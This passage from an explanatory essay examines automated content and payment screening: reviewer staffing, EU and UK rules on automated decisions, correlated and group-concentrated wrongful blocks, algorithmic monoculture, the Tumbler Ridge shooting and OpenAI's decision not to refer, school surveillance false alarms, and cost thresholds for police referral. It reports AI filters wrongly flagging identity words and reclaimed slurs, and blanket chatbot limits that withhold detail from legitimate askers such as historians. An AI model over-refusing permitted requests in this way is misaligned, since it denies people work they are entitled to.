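| 20 seconds per message | 1,260 | 9 |
| 60 seconds per message | 420 | 27 |
| 60 seconds, with 7.5 minutes' rest after every 50 minutes | 365 | 30 |
| 60 seconds, with one test for every two real messages | 280 | 40 |
| 60 seconds, with a second reading of whatever the first reviewer clears | 224 | 49 |
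| 2.3 minutes, the control group's pace in the phishing trial | 184 | 60 |

Cutting the review time to 20 seconds reduces the number of reviewers needed each day by 18. If the review cost of 2 is all staff time, this saves about 14,600 a day. If the faster pace makes reviewers miss three more of the 950 harmful messages, those misses cost more than it saves.

Human reviewers can miss serious defects when time is short. Staff at a Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case, checking over a dozen requirements in roughly 55 pages, according to Worledge and colleagues. The study's research assistants took 14 minutes to apply its checklist. Of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4 percent had defects serious enough that it should have refused them.

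An operator who can afford only nine reviewers should probably have them spend a minute on each of the 3,780 messages where review would prevent the greatest loss, and let the filter decide the rest. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise an obvious advertisement, but not to look up a customer's past payments.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if it plays a determining role in what a lender does. By the same reasoning, a flag that reviewers almost always follow might count as an automated decision, even though a person confirms it.

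Vargas Penagos explains that the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. But a law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Vargas Penagos argues that the EU's Digital Services Act does this for content moderation, so platforms don't need a person to review every removal. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amending data protection law, but negotiations still had to follow, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

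Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. The Act doesn't class content moderation as high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't cover it. The Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

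The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the UK version of Article 22. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and moved the law from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health information, which matters to anyone screening patient emails.

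The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance in March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May. Chambers and Partners say the practical test for employers is whether a person is actively involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. By that test, an account suspension is still an automated decision if someone only reviews it the next day or checks a sample of suspensions each month. The operator must then tell the account holder about the decision and let them contest it and have a human reconsider it.

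## Wrongful blocks that fall on the same people

A filter's average error rate doesn't show whose messages it wrongly blocks. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of all legitimate messages. Every sender could face a 1 percent risk, or 95 percent of senders could face a 0.5 percent risk while the rest face a 10.5 percent risk. The table shows what happens to people who each send 20 legitimate messages.

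| Wrongful-block rate | Lose at least one message | Lose three or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% (everyone) | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% (95% of senders) | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10.5% (the other 5%) | 89.1% | 35.2% |

When error rates are uneven, fewer senders have any message wrongly blocked (13.5 percent, compared with 18.2 percent when rates are even), but far more have several blocked. If the service suspends an account after three blocked messages, the even filter wrongly suspends about 100 of every 100,000 senders. The uneven filter wrongly suspends about 1,770, nearly all from the small group. The service could truthfully publish the same 1 percent error rate in both cases.

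In the table, each of a sender's messages has an independent chance of being wrongly blocked, which is often too optimistic. If a sender shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, that name appears on every payment they send, so a filter that stops one payment will probably stop them all.

Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. This can happen when senders share a feature that the filter misreads, such as a dialect, a name or a reclaimed slur. It can also happen when many services use the same filter, so that a sender blocked by one is blocked by all of them, or when services use different filters that make the same mistakes.

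### Features that a group shares

In early research on this problem, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that features of African-American English were associated with labels marking text as hateful in the data used to train classifiers. A classifier could therefore learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of hate.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, checked whether commercial services still had such problems. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API. The texts came from four research collections, each balanced between hateful and harmless examples. On long online comments, Perspective wrongly flagged the smallest share of harmless texts, 3.3 percent, and Google the largest, 58.4 percent.

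Some results for particular groups were much worse. One set had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

To isolate the effect of single words, Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 compared with its counterpart. The effect was small for some groups, and words for Latin Americans often lowered the score. Scores from OpenAI's service changed least.

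The data in these collections may explain why this happens. In one collection, 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral words for these groups were labeled as hate. A classifier trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating those words as evidence of hate. On a real service, people mostly mention their religion or sexuality in passing, so the same shortcut leads to wrongful blocks.

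The researchers also read a sample of 928 texts that the services had flagged but the collections labelled harmless. Neutral statements containing an identity word accounted for 6 to 27 percent of these errors, depending on the service. Replies opposing hate speech accounted for 6 to 9 percent, and dialect for 1 to 7 percent. They thought another 2 to 13 percent of the texts were hateful, so some of the apparent mistakes were labelling errors.

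The collections contain far more hate and difficult cases than ordinary traffic, so these figures are not error rates for a live service. The audit also grouped texts by the people they mention and had no data on who wrote them. Gay people probably use the word "gay" more than others do and so face more of these errors, but the audit can't measure how many more.

The same services missed a lot of hate that avoided identity words. In a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless texts but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones. A filter can therefore block a group's own messages while letting through abuse aimed at that group.

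### The case of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder to screen than neutral identity words because the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who writes it. *Policy Over Purpose* tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people and women. The systems included GPT-4o, small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, four specialised moderation systems and Perspective, and most were already old when the audit appeared in 2026.

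Members of each targeted group had labelled the posts, and a majority of them judged about 59 percent of the slur uses to be reclaimed. The systems agreed with these majority judgments at close to chance level, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 overall. For the slur aimed at Black people, no system scored above 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots.

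Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. When the researchers told the moderation model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of its improvement came from flagging less of both kinds, so it would also have let more abuse through.

The labels are also somewhat suspect. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected them from 21 people recruited through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Agreement between these annotators, on a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.06 for the slur aimed at Black people, 0.15 for the one aimed at LGBTQ people and 0.21 for the one aimed at women. The systems' low scores therefore partly reflect unstable labels, because no filter can reliably match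 a majority that would change with a different handful of annotators.

The question about reclamation also asked annotators to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. In ordinary use, neither a person nor a model can tell whether the author belongs to the group from a short post that doesn't reveal it. A more capable model might read the text better, but it still wouldn't know the author's identity, which decides the case.

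### One filter for many services

A filter's systematic errors matter more when many services use it. Hartmann and colleagues report that in 2021 Perspective handled 500 million requests a day and had customers including the New York Times and Vox Media. If Perspective wrongly flagged a commenter's way of writing, that person could have had comments blocked on several sites.

Suppose people each post the same legitimate comment on three sites. If each site uses a different filter, and each filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate comments independently of the others, about 8 people in a million lose all three comments. If all three sites switch to one better filter that wrongly blocks only 1 percent, the total number of wrongful blocks halves, but 10,000 people in a million lose all three comments.

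Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that it can harm even the organisations that adopt the better algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. If both use the same ranking, the firm that chooses second must take the next name on a list that may be wrong. With an independent ranking, it would have a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

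"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always a case where the algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator and each of two firms does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet in that case both firms would hire better people on average if they both used independent human evaluators.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, doesn't usually wrong the applicants it turns away. The moral problem begins when many employers apply the same rule and shut someone out of much of working life. How serious the problem is depends on how many organisations use the rule and how important the opportunity is. By that standard, losing access to every newspaper's comment section is a much smaller harm than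 losing access to every bank.

The first half of Creel and Hellman's argument is weaker for message screening. They accept that an organisation can wrong someone by breaking a promise, and a bank has usually agreed to carry out its customers' legitimate payments, so a single wrongful block can be a wrong in itself. The second half of the argument still applies, because repeated exclusion does damage that no single decision explains.

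Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that applicants can benefit from monoculture, where every firm uses the same algorithm. In their model, an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates highly gets offers from every firm and can choose the best one. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work with or without a shared algorithm, but on average they get jobs they like better with one. Some strong applicants lose out, however, because a single bad rating can lose them every job. If many firms had evaluated them independently, at least one would probably have recognised their ability.

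*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulated hiring with real CVs and language models. Applicants got jobs they had ranked higher when every firm used the same model.

The gain to applicants and the loss to firms don't carry over easily to message screening, because both depend on competition for a fixed number of places. Wrongly stopping one bank customer's payment doesn't free up a place for another's, and a social network's filter doesn't become less accurate because a rival uses it too. Operators have to weigh making fewer mistakes in total against making mistakes that leave the same people with no alternative.

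### Different filters that make the same mistakes

Switching to a different supplier helps only if its filter errs on different messages. Suppose two filters each wrongly flag a share p of legitimate messages. If their errors were independent, both would flag a share p². If their errors were identical, both would flag a share p. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) locates a pair between those extremes: it is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The share of legitimate messages that both filters wrongly flag is

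p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table applies this to two filters that each err on 2 percent of legitimate messages.

| Correlation | Both filters err | Per million legitimate messages |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.04% | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 2,360 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 10,200 |
| 0.9 | 1.80% | 18,040 |
| 1 | 2.00% | 20,000 |

Blocking only the messages that both filters flag reduces wrongful blocks by a factor of 50 if the filters' errors are independent, but only by about half if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, when one filter wrongly flags a message, the other does too 51 percent of the time. Correlated errors also limit how many wrongful blocks a second filter can reverse when it decides appeals.

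The operator can measure ρ by running both filters on labelled legitimate messages. If each wrongly flags 200 out of 10,000 and they share 102 of those errors, the correlation is 0.5.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use a related measure, dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. In the example, that ratio is 1.02 ÷ 0.04, or about 25.

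They then tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. They trained models on US census data to predict people's employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance coverage. All three models learned from the same people in one arrangement and from separate samples in the other. Across this and two other datasets, models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often, although average error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements.

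Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In Bommasani and colleagues' image experiments, models trained from scratch on one dataset failed the same people more often than models built on a shared pretrained model. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation between filters' wrongful blocks, because it can't be estimated from a list of suppliers' components.

Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes among 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

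The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value for ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, two filters that both misjudge a legitimate message must give the same wrong answer. The result still suggests that two accurate models from different companies may not provide independent judgments.

The CV experiment by Kim and colleagues is more like screening. Twenty simulated employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the models' shared errors.

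### How much correlation is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such comparisons depend on what the researcher counts as independent. Two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When the three researchers reanalysed the multiple-choice data and allowed difficulty to vary by question, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

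The measured correlation also depended on which models were included. OpenAI's models looked almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but the correlation appeared once they added models from other companies. If every model in a study shares a weakness, its effects can look like question difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

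This is a strong objection to claims that AI models have become too alike, but it matters less to someone whose legitimate messages keep being blocked. Suppose 4 percent of legitimate messages are hard to judge, and two filters each independently flag a random half of those and none of the others. Each filter then errs on 2 percent of legitimate messages and both err on 1 percent, so their errors have a correlation of 0.49. Measured against a baseline that allows for difficulty, the filters would show no monoculture, yet the people who write the hard messages would suffer almost as much as in the earlier example.

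The remedy depends on why filters wrongly block the same people. If a message is hard for any system that sees only its text, adding another text filter won't help much, but information about the sender might. If two filters share a flaw because they learned from the same data, training on different data might fix it.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when one dataset can produce several models that fail on different inputs. Retraining with fresh randomness can help if the errors come from chance in the training process, but it can't supply examples that the data lacks. If one legitimate message in 1,000 is in a particular dialect, a random training set of 1,000 legitimate messages has a 37 percent chance of containing none in that dialect. Every model trained on that set may then misjudge messages in the dialect. With 5,000 messages, the chance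 falls below 1 percent, although a model would rarely learn much from a single example.

### Why two kinds of equality conflict

An operator who finds that a filter treats groups differently may want to equalise its errors, so that legitimate senders in every group face the same risk of a wrongful block and harmful messages have the same chance of detection. The operator may also want a given flag or score to indicate the same probability of harm in every group. These goals generally conflict when the proportion of messages that are harmful differs between groups.

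Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones in each of two groups. In group A, 5 percent of messages are harmful, and in group B, 1 percent are. The filter's flags are then correct 83 percent of the time in group A but only 48 percent in group B. To raise group B to 83 percent without catching fewer harmful messages, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate in that group to about 0.19 percent. Legitimate senders in group A would then be about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

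The conflict also applies to calibrated scores. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, b. Let m be the average score of legitimate messages and h the average score of harmful ones. Then

b = (1 − b)m + bh, which gives b ÷ (1 − b) = m ÷ (1 − h)

If m and h were the same in both groups, the right-hand side would be too, so the base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is a perfect filter, which scores every legitimate message 0 and every harmful one 1.

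An operator should first check that the difference in base rates is real, because biased labels or an unrepresentative sample can create a false one. Hartmann and colleagues cite a well-known hate speech collection in which a single author wrote 90 percent of the racist tweets. A classifier trained on it might learn to detect that author's style as much as racism.

If the difference is real, keeping the scores calibrated seems the better starting point, because cost-based thresholds need scores that match the actual probabilities. But a high wrongful-block rate isn't acceptable just because the scores are calibrated. The legitimate senders in group A did nothing to raise their group's base rate, and the operator should count their losses in full.

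Equalising wrongful blocks between groups can also fail to improve screening, because the operator could do it by blocking more legitimate messages from the group that currently suffers fewer wrongful blocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. Blocking more messages might answer the comparative complaint that one group fares worse than another, but it doesn't help a person whose legitimate payment still doesn't arrive.

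Even a filter with equal error rates can keep failing the same individuals. Creel and Hellman make this argument in theory, and the census experiment by Bommasani and colleagues supports it. Shared failures in that experiment were clearly more common than chance when measured by individual, but close to chance when measured by racial group.

### Finding the people affected

The obvious first step is to compare error rates by group, but this requires enough messages from each group. In the opening example, a random sample of 1,000 legitimate messages would contain about 50 from the small group, and the filter would wrongly block about five of them. An audit therefore has to sample each group separately.

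Many services don't know their senders' ethnicity or religion and have good reasons not to collect it. They can still compare wrongful blocks across languages, scripts and regions. They can also repeat the word-swapping test, which needs no information about senders and no new labels. If changing "Muslim" to "Christian" in an ordinary sentence moves its score across the threshold, the filter has a fault.

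Counting blocks per sender is just as useful. If 1 percent of all messages are wrongly blocked but some legitimate senders lose one in ten, the count will reveal those senders even if nobody has identified what they have in common. They might be customers with long surnames, or people who write about a disease whose name resembles that of a drug.

### Separate thresholds

Thresholds that differ by language or script are fairly easy to defend. As with the Devanagari names discussed earlier, the operator is correcting a measurement error, and senders in both scripts benefit when a score means the same thing in each.

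Thresholds that differ by race or religion are much harder to use. The service would have to know or guess each sender's group, the law may forbid such treatment, and abusive senders could pretend to belong to the group with the higher threshold. Changing a threshold also gives the filter no new information about a message. As with ShieldGemma, raising the threshold for posts that contain slurs would release more abuse along with more reclaimed uses.

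The cost formula can justify a higher blocking threshold for some senders without considering group membership. If a sender's tenth wrongful block does ten times as much damage as the first, C_FP rises from 50 to 500. With the cost of a miss unchanged at 5,000, the threshold rises from about 1 percent to 9 percent. The operator could apply this higher threshold to any sender whom reviewers have repeatedly cleared.

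### A second check of a different kind

A second check works best when it uses information that the filter doesn't have. If the filter wrongly flags 2 percent of legitimate messages, adding a second text filter with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors leaves 1.02 percent wrongly blocked. Using a phone call to the customer instead, one that wrongly confirms one in ten of the filter's mistakes, leaves only 0.2 percent. The phone call can be less accurate overall than the second filter and still leave only about a fifth as many wrongful blocks.

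For a name match, the second check might be a date of birth. For a post with a reclaimed slur, it might be the surrounding conversation or the sender's history. *Policy Over Purpose* recommends human review for language whose meaning depends on the speaker. That will help only if reviewers see this context, because even annotators from the targeted groups disagreed.

A second check can also release harmful messages. At the earlier prices, a single reviewer who released one in ten harmful messages cost more than leaving every flagged message blocked. The operator should therefore reserve the check for cases where it is very reliable or where a block does unusual damage. Senders who have already lost several messages are a natural choice for this check.

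### Limits on repeated blocks

A service can require a person to review a sender's record before the filter blocks a third message from that sender in a given period. In the opening example, this rule would lead to about 1,770 reviews per 100,000 legitimate senders, and all but about 13 would concern the small group with the 10.5 percent error rate. The service can therefore identify the people whom the filter repeatedly blocks by mistake without recording their dialect or religion.

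Persistent spammers would reach the limit too, and on some services they would greatly outnumber the legitimate senders. The third message should therefore wait for a reviewer. If the service let it through, spammers would soon learn to send two throwaway messages first. Senders who open a new account for every message would never reach the limit, but the filter could keep blocking them.

Creel and Hellman favour breaking up systematic exclusion, including by adding some randomness to decisions. Randomness suits job applications, where a qualified person rejected by one employer might then succeed with another, but it suits message screening less well because a scammer can resend the same message until the filter happens to release it.

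A review helps the sender only if the filter uses the result. When a bank establishes that a customer is not the sanctioned person with the same name, it should record this so the same match doesn't stop the next payment. The exemption should cover only that customer and that list entry. It should lapse if either record changes, since a new date of birth or alias on the list could mean the match is now correct.

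## Harm from messages that get through

Harmful messages get through for several reasons, and a better filter removes only one of them. For example, an exemption that keeps a customer's payments from being blocked repeatedly can also let a harmful payment through.

### Four kinds of miss

The filter may never flag a harmful message, as when Halifax's sanctions screening failed to match a listed politician's name. A reviewer may clear a message that the filter flagged. The service may recognise the harm but respond too weakly or too late, for example by deleting a threat without telling anyone. It may also block the sender, who then returns under another account.

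Suppose 1,000 people each send one harmful message. The table shows how many the service misses at each stage, using invented failure rates.

| Kind of miss | Failure rate | Messages missed |
|---|---|---:|
| The filter never flags it | 5% of all harmful messages | 50 |
| A reviewer clears it | 10% of those flagged | 95 |
| The response is too weak | 20% of those judged harmful | 171 |
| The sender returns and does the harm anyway | 10% of the rest | 68 |

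The service misses 384 of the 1,000 messages, although its filter has a recall of 95 percent. A perfect filter would prevent only 32 of these misses, because the later stages would fail on some of the extra messages it caught. A response that was always strong enough would prevent 154 of them.

Outsiders often can't tell whether filters missed a harmful message or staff saw it and left it up. Either could explain why four-fifths of one day's hateful tweets were still on Twitter five months later.

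### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

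OpenAI gave its account of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, according to the letter, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

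The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. The letter doesn't mention whether the filters flagged anything on the second account, so they may have missed her later conversations as well.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. They now allow that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to check the thresholds in its automated systems regularly.

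According to the letter, OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use before the shooting, applying them to old bans might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police in time. An operator that lowers a threshold should recheck the serious cases that fell just short of the old one.

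### What the lawsuits dispute

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and that people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In the September complaints, plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

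British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected the review team's advice, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, noted that no court had tested these allegations. The claim that leaders overruled staff relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

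In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs may show how clear the warning signs were, but only evidence from inside the company can show who decided against a referral.

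Both sides agree that the filter flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that OpenAI banned it without calling the police, so a more sensitive filter would have changed nothing in June 2025. If OpenAI's version is right, its threshold for referring cases to the police was too strict, and new criteria may fix that. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and someone with more authority refused to act. In that case, the company would need a rule about who can overrule its investigators, and a written reason each time it happens, rather than new criteria.

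The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies. Nobody outside the case can judge yet whether a report to the police eight months before the shooting would have prevented it, because that depends on what the police could have done with the report.

In another case, a referral did lead to action. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. Federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May 2026. The woman had also saved many of the harassing messages he sent her. Police arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation.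 His messages to ChatGPT identified a victim and a deadline, so they would probably have met even a strict threshold for referral. The case is therefore weak evidence for referring people whose messages are vaguer.

### The cost of a lower threshold

American schools have tried a much lower threshold. Thousands of districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. One product, Gaggle, covers around 1,500 districts, according to New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

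For *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) obtained figures from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle's precision was therefore somewhat over one-third, far better than the 8.7 percent in the opening example. But an alert that officials took seriously did not necessarily involve a danger to anyone's life.

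Some of the false alarms in Lawrence were fairly mild. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office over suspected nudity, and the system had already deleted their pictures. Copies on the students' own devices showed that the alarm was false.

In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican wrote in a chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the software and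 should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

He has a point, because the filter didn't make the arrest. A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a school has little chance to ask what the girl meant before it calls. However, a company that sells alerts to schools in Tennessee can foresee this, and should count it as part of the harm from a false alarm.

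In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in danger, but the figures don't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these compulsory examinations as traumatic and damaging.

In Vancouver, Washington, school monitoring triggered alerts about nearly 2,200 students within a year, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At one arts school, the share was about one in four. The district also accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots that had no password protection, some of which showed students writing about suicide attempts.

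The benefits are harder to count. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver said that even less serious alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. These reports are some evidence of benefit, but they don't show how many of those students a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and noted how little research there is on whether the products work. Ten of the companies reported using AI to flag students, but only six reported having people review the flags. No study published in 2026 appears to measure whether monitoring reduces suicide or violence. Researchers could start by comparing districts that adopted it at different times.

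### When to call the police

The cost formula from the pricing section needs one change here, because a referral doesn't always prevent the harm. Let p be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, H the harm of the attack, e the share of attacks that a referral would prevent, and W the harm of referring an innocent person. A referral is worthwhile when

p > W ÷ (W + e × H)

Suppose H is 1,000,000, W is 1,000 and e is 0.5. The service should call the police when the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 500, so at the threshold it reports about 500 innocent people for every real attacker. Many people would accept that ratio when the threat is a mass shooting. But e depends on how many referrals the police receive, and if they get so many that they can only glance at each one and e falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to about 1 in 50. A service that lowers its threshold can therefore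 make each of its referrals less useful.

Even a tiny error rate produces many mistaken referrals on a large service. If ChatGPT had 500 million users and OpenAI wrongly referred one in 100,000, the police would receive 5,000 mistaken reports. OpenAI actually made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline, and the total doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users OpenAI failed to refer. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027. To be useful, they would need to include what the police found.

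### Responses between silence and the police

Besides ignoring a message or calling the police, a service could answer more cautiously and suggest a helpline, or contact someone close to the user, such as a parent. The table gives invented values for the downsides and benefits of each response, with the harm of an attack still at 1,000,000. The last column shows when each response becomes the best choice.

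| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Attacks prevented | Best when the chance of an attack is |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Answer normally | 0 | 0% | below 1 in 50,000 |
| Answer cautiously, suggest a helpline | 1 | 5% | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,060 |
| Contact someone close to the user | 50 | 20% | 1 in 3,060 to 1 in 320 |
| Call the police | 1,000 | 50% | above 1 in 320 |

Each boundary is the extra harm to an innocent user divided by the extra harm prevented if the user is dangerous. Calling the police instead of a parent does 950 more units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 300,000 more units if the user is dangerous, so it is justified only if the odds of an attack are at least 950 to 300,000, or about 1 to 316.

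The milder responses raise the risk threshold for calling the police from 1 in 500 to 1 in 320, so fewer innocent people get a visit. They also let the service respond to users whose risk is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, whom it would otherwise ignore. A school could do the same by having a counsellor talk to a student before anyone calls the police.

No service has seen enough attackers to calibrate a score at 1 in 320, so people have to place cases on such a scale using judgement and written criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar sequence. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. OpenAI investigates a limited number of serious cases more deeply, using structured risk criteria, and in some sensitive cases it may contact other people who are well placed to help. It notifies the police when the risk to others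 is imminent and credible.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced further steps that don't require a person to intervene. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and will give less detail about past mass attacks. It will also be able to end conversations in which the user fixates on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users under 18 will lose practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent. But the limits on past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so a historian will get the same less detailed answer as someone looking for an attack to copy.

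Banning a user stops the chatbot from helping them, but the company can then no longer see what they do next unless it recognises them when they return. Before banning someone for violence, a service should decide whether anyone else needs to know, and keep the records that person would need. Linking accounts by device or payment card would catch more returning users, but it could also implicate relatives who share a computer.

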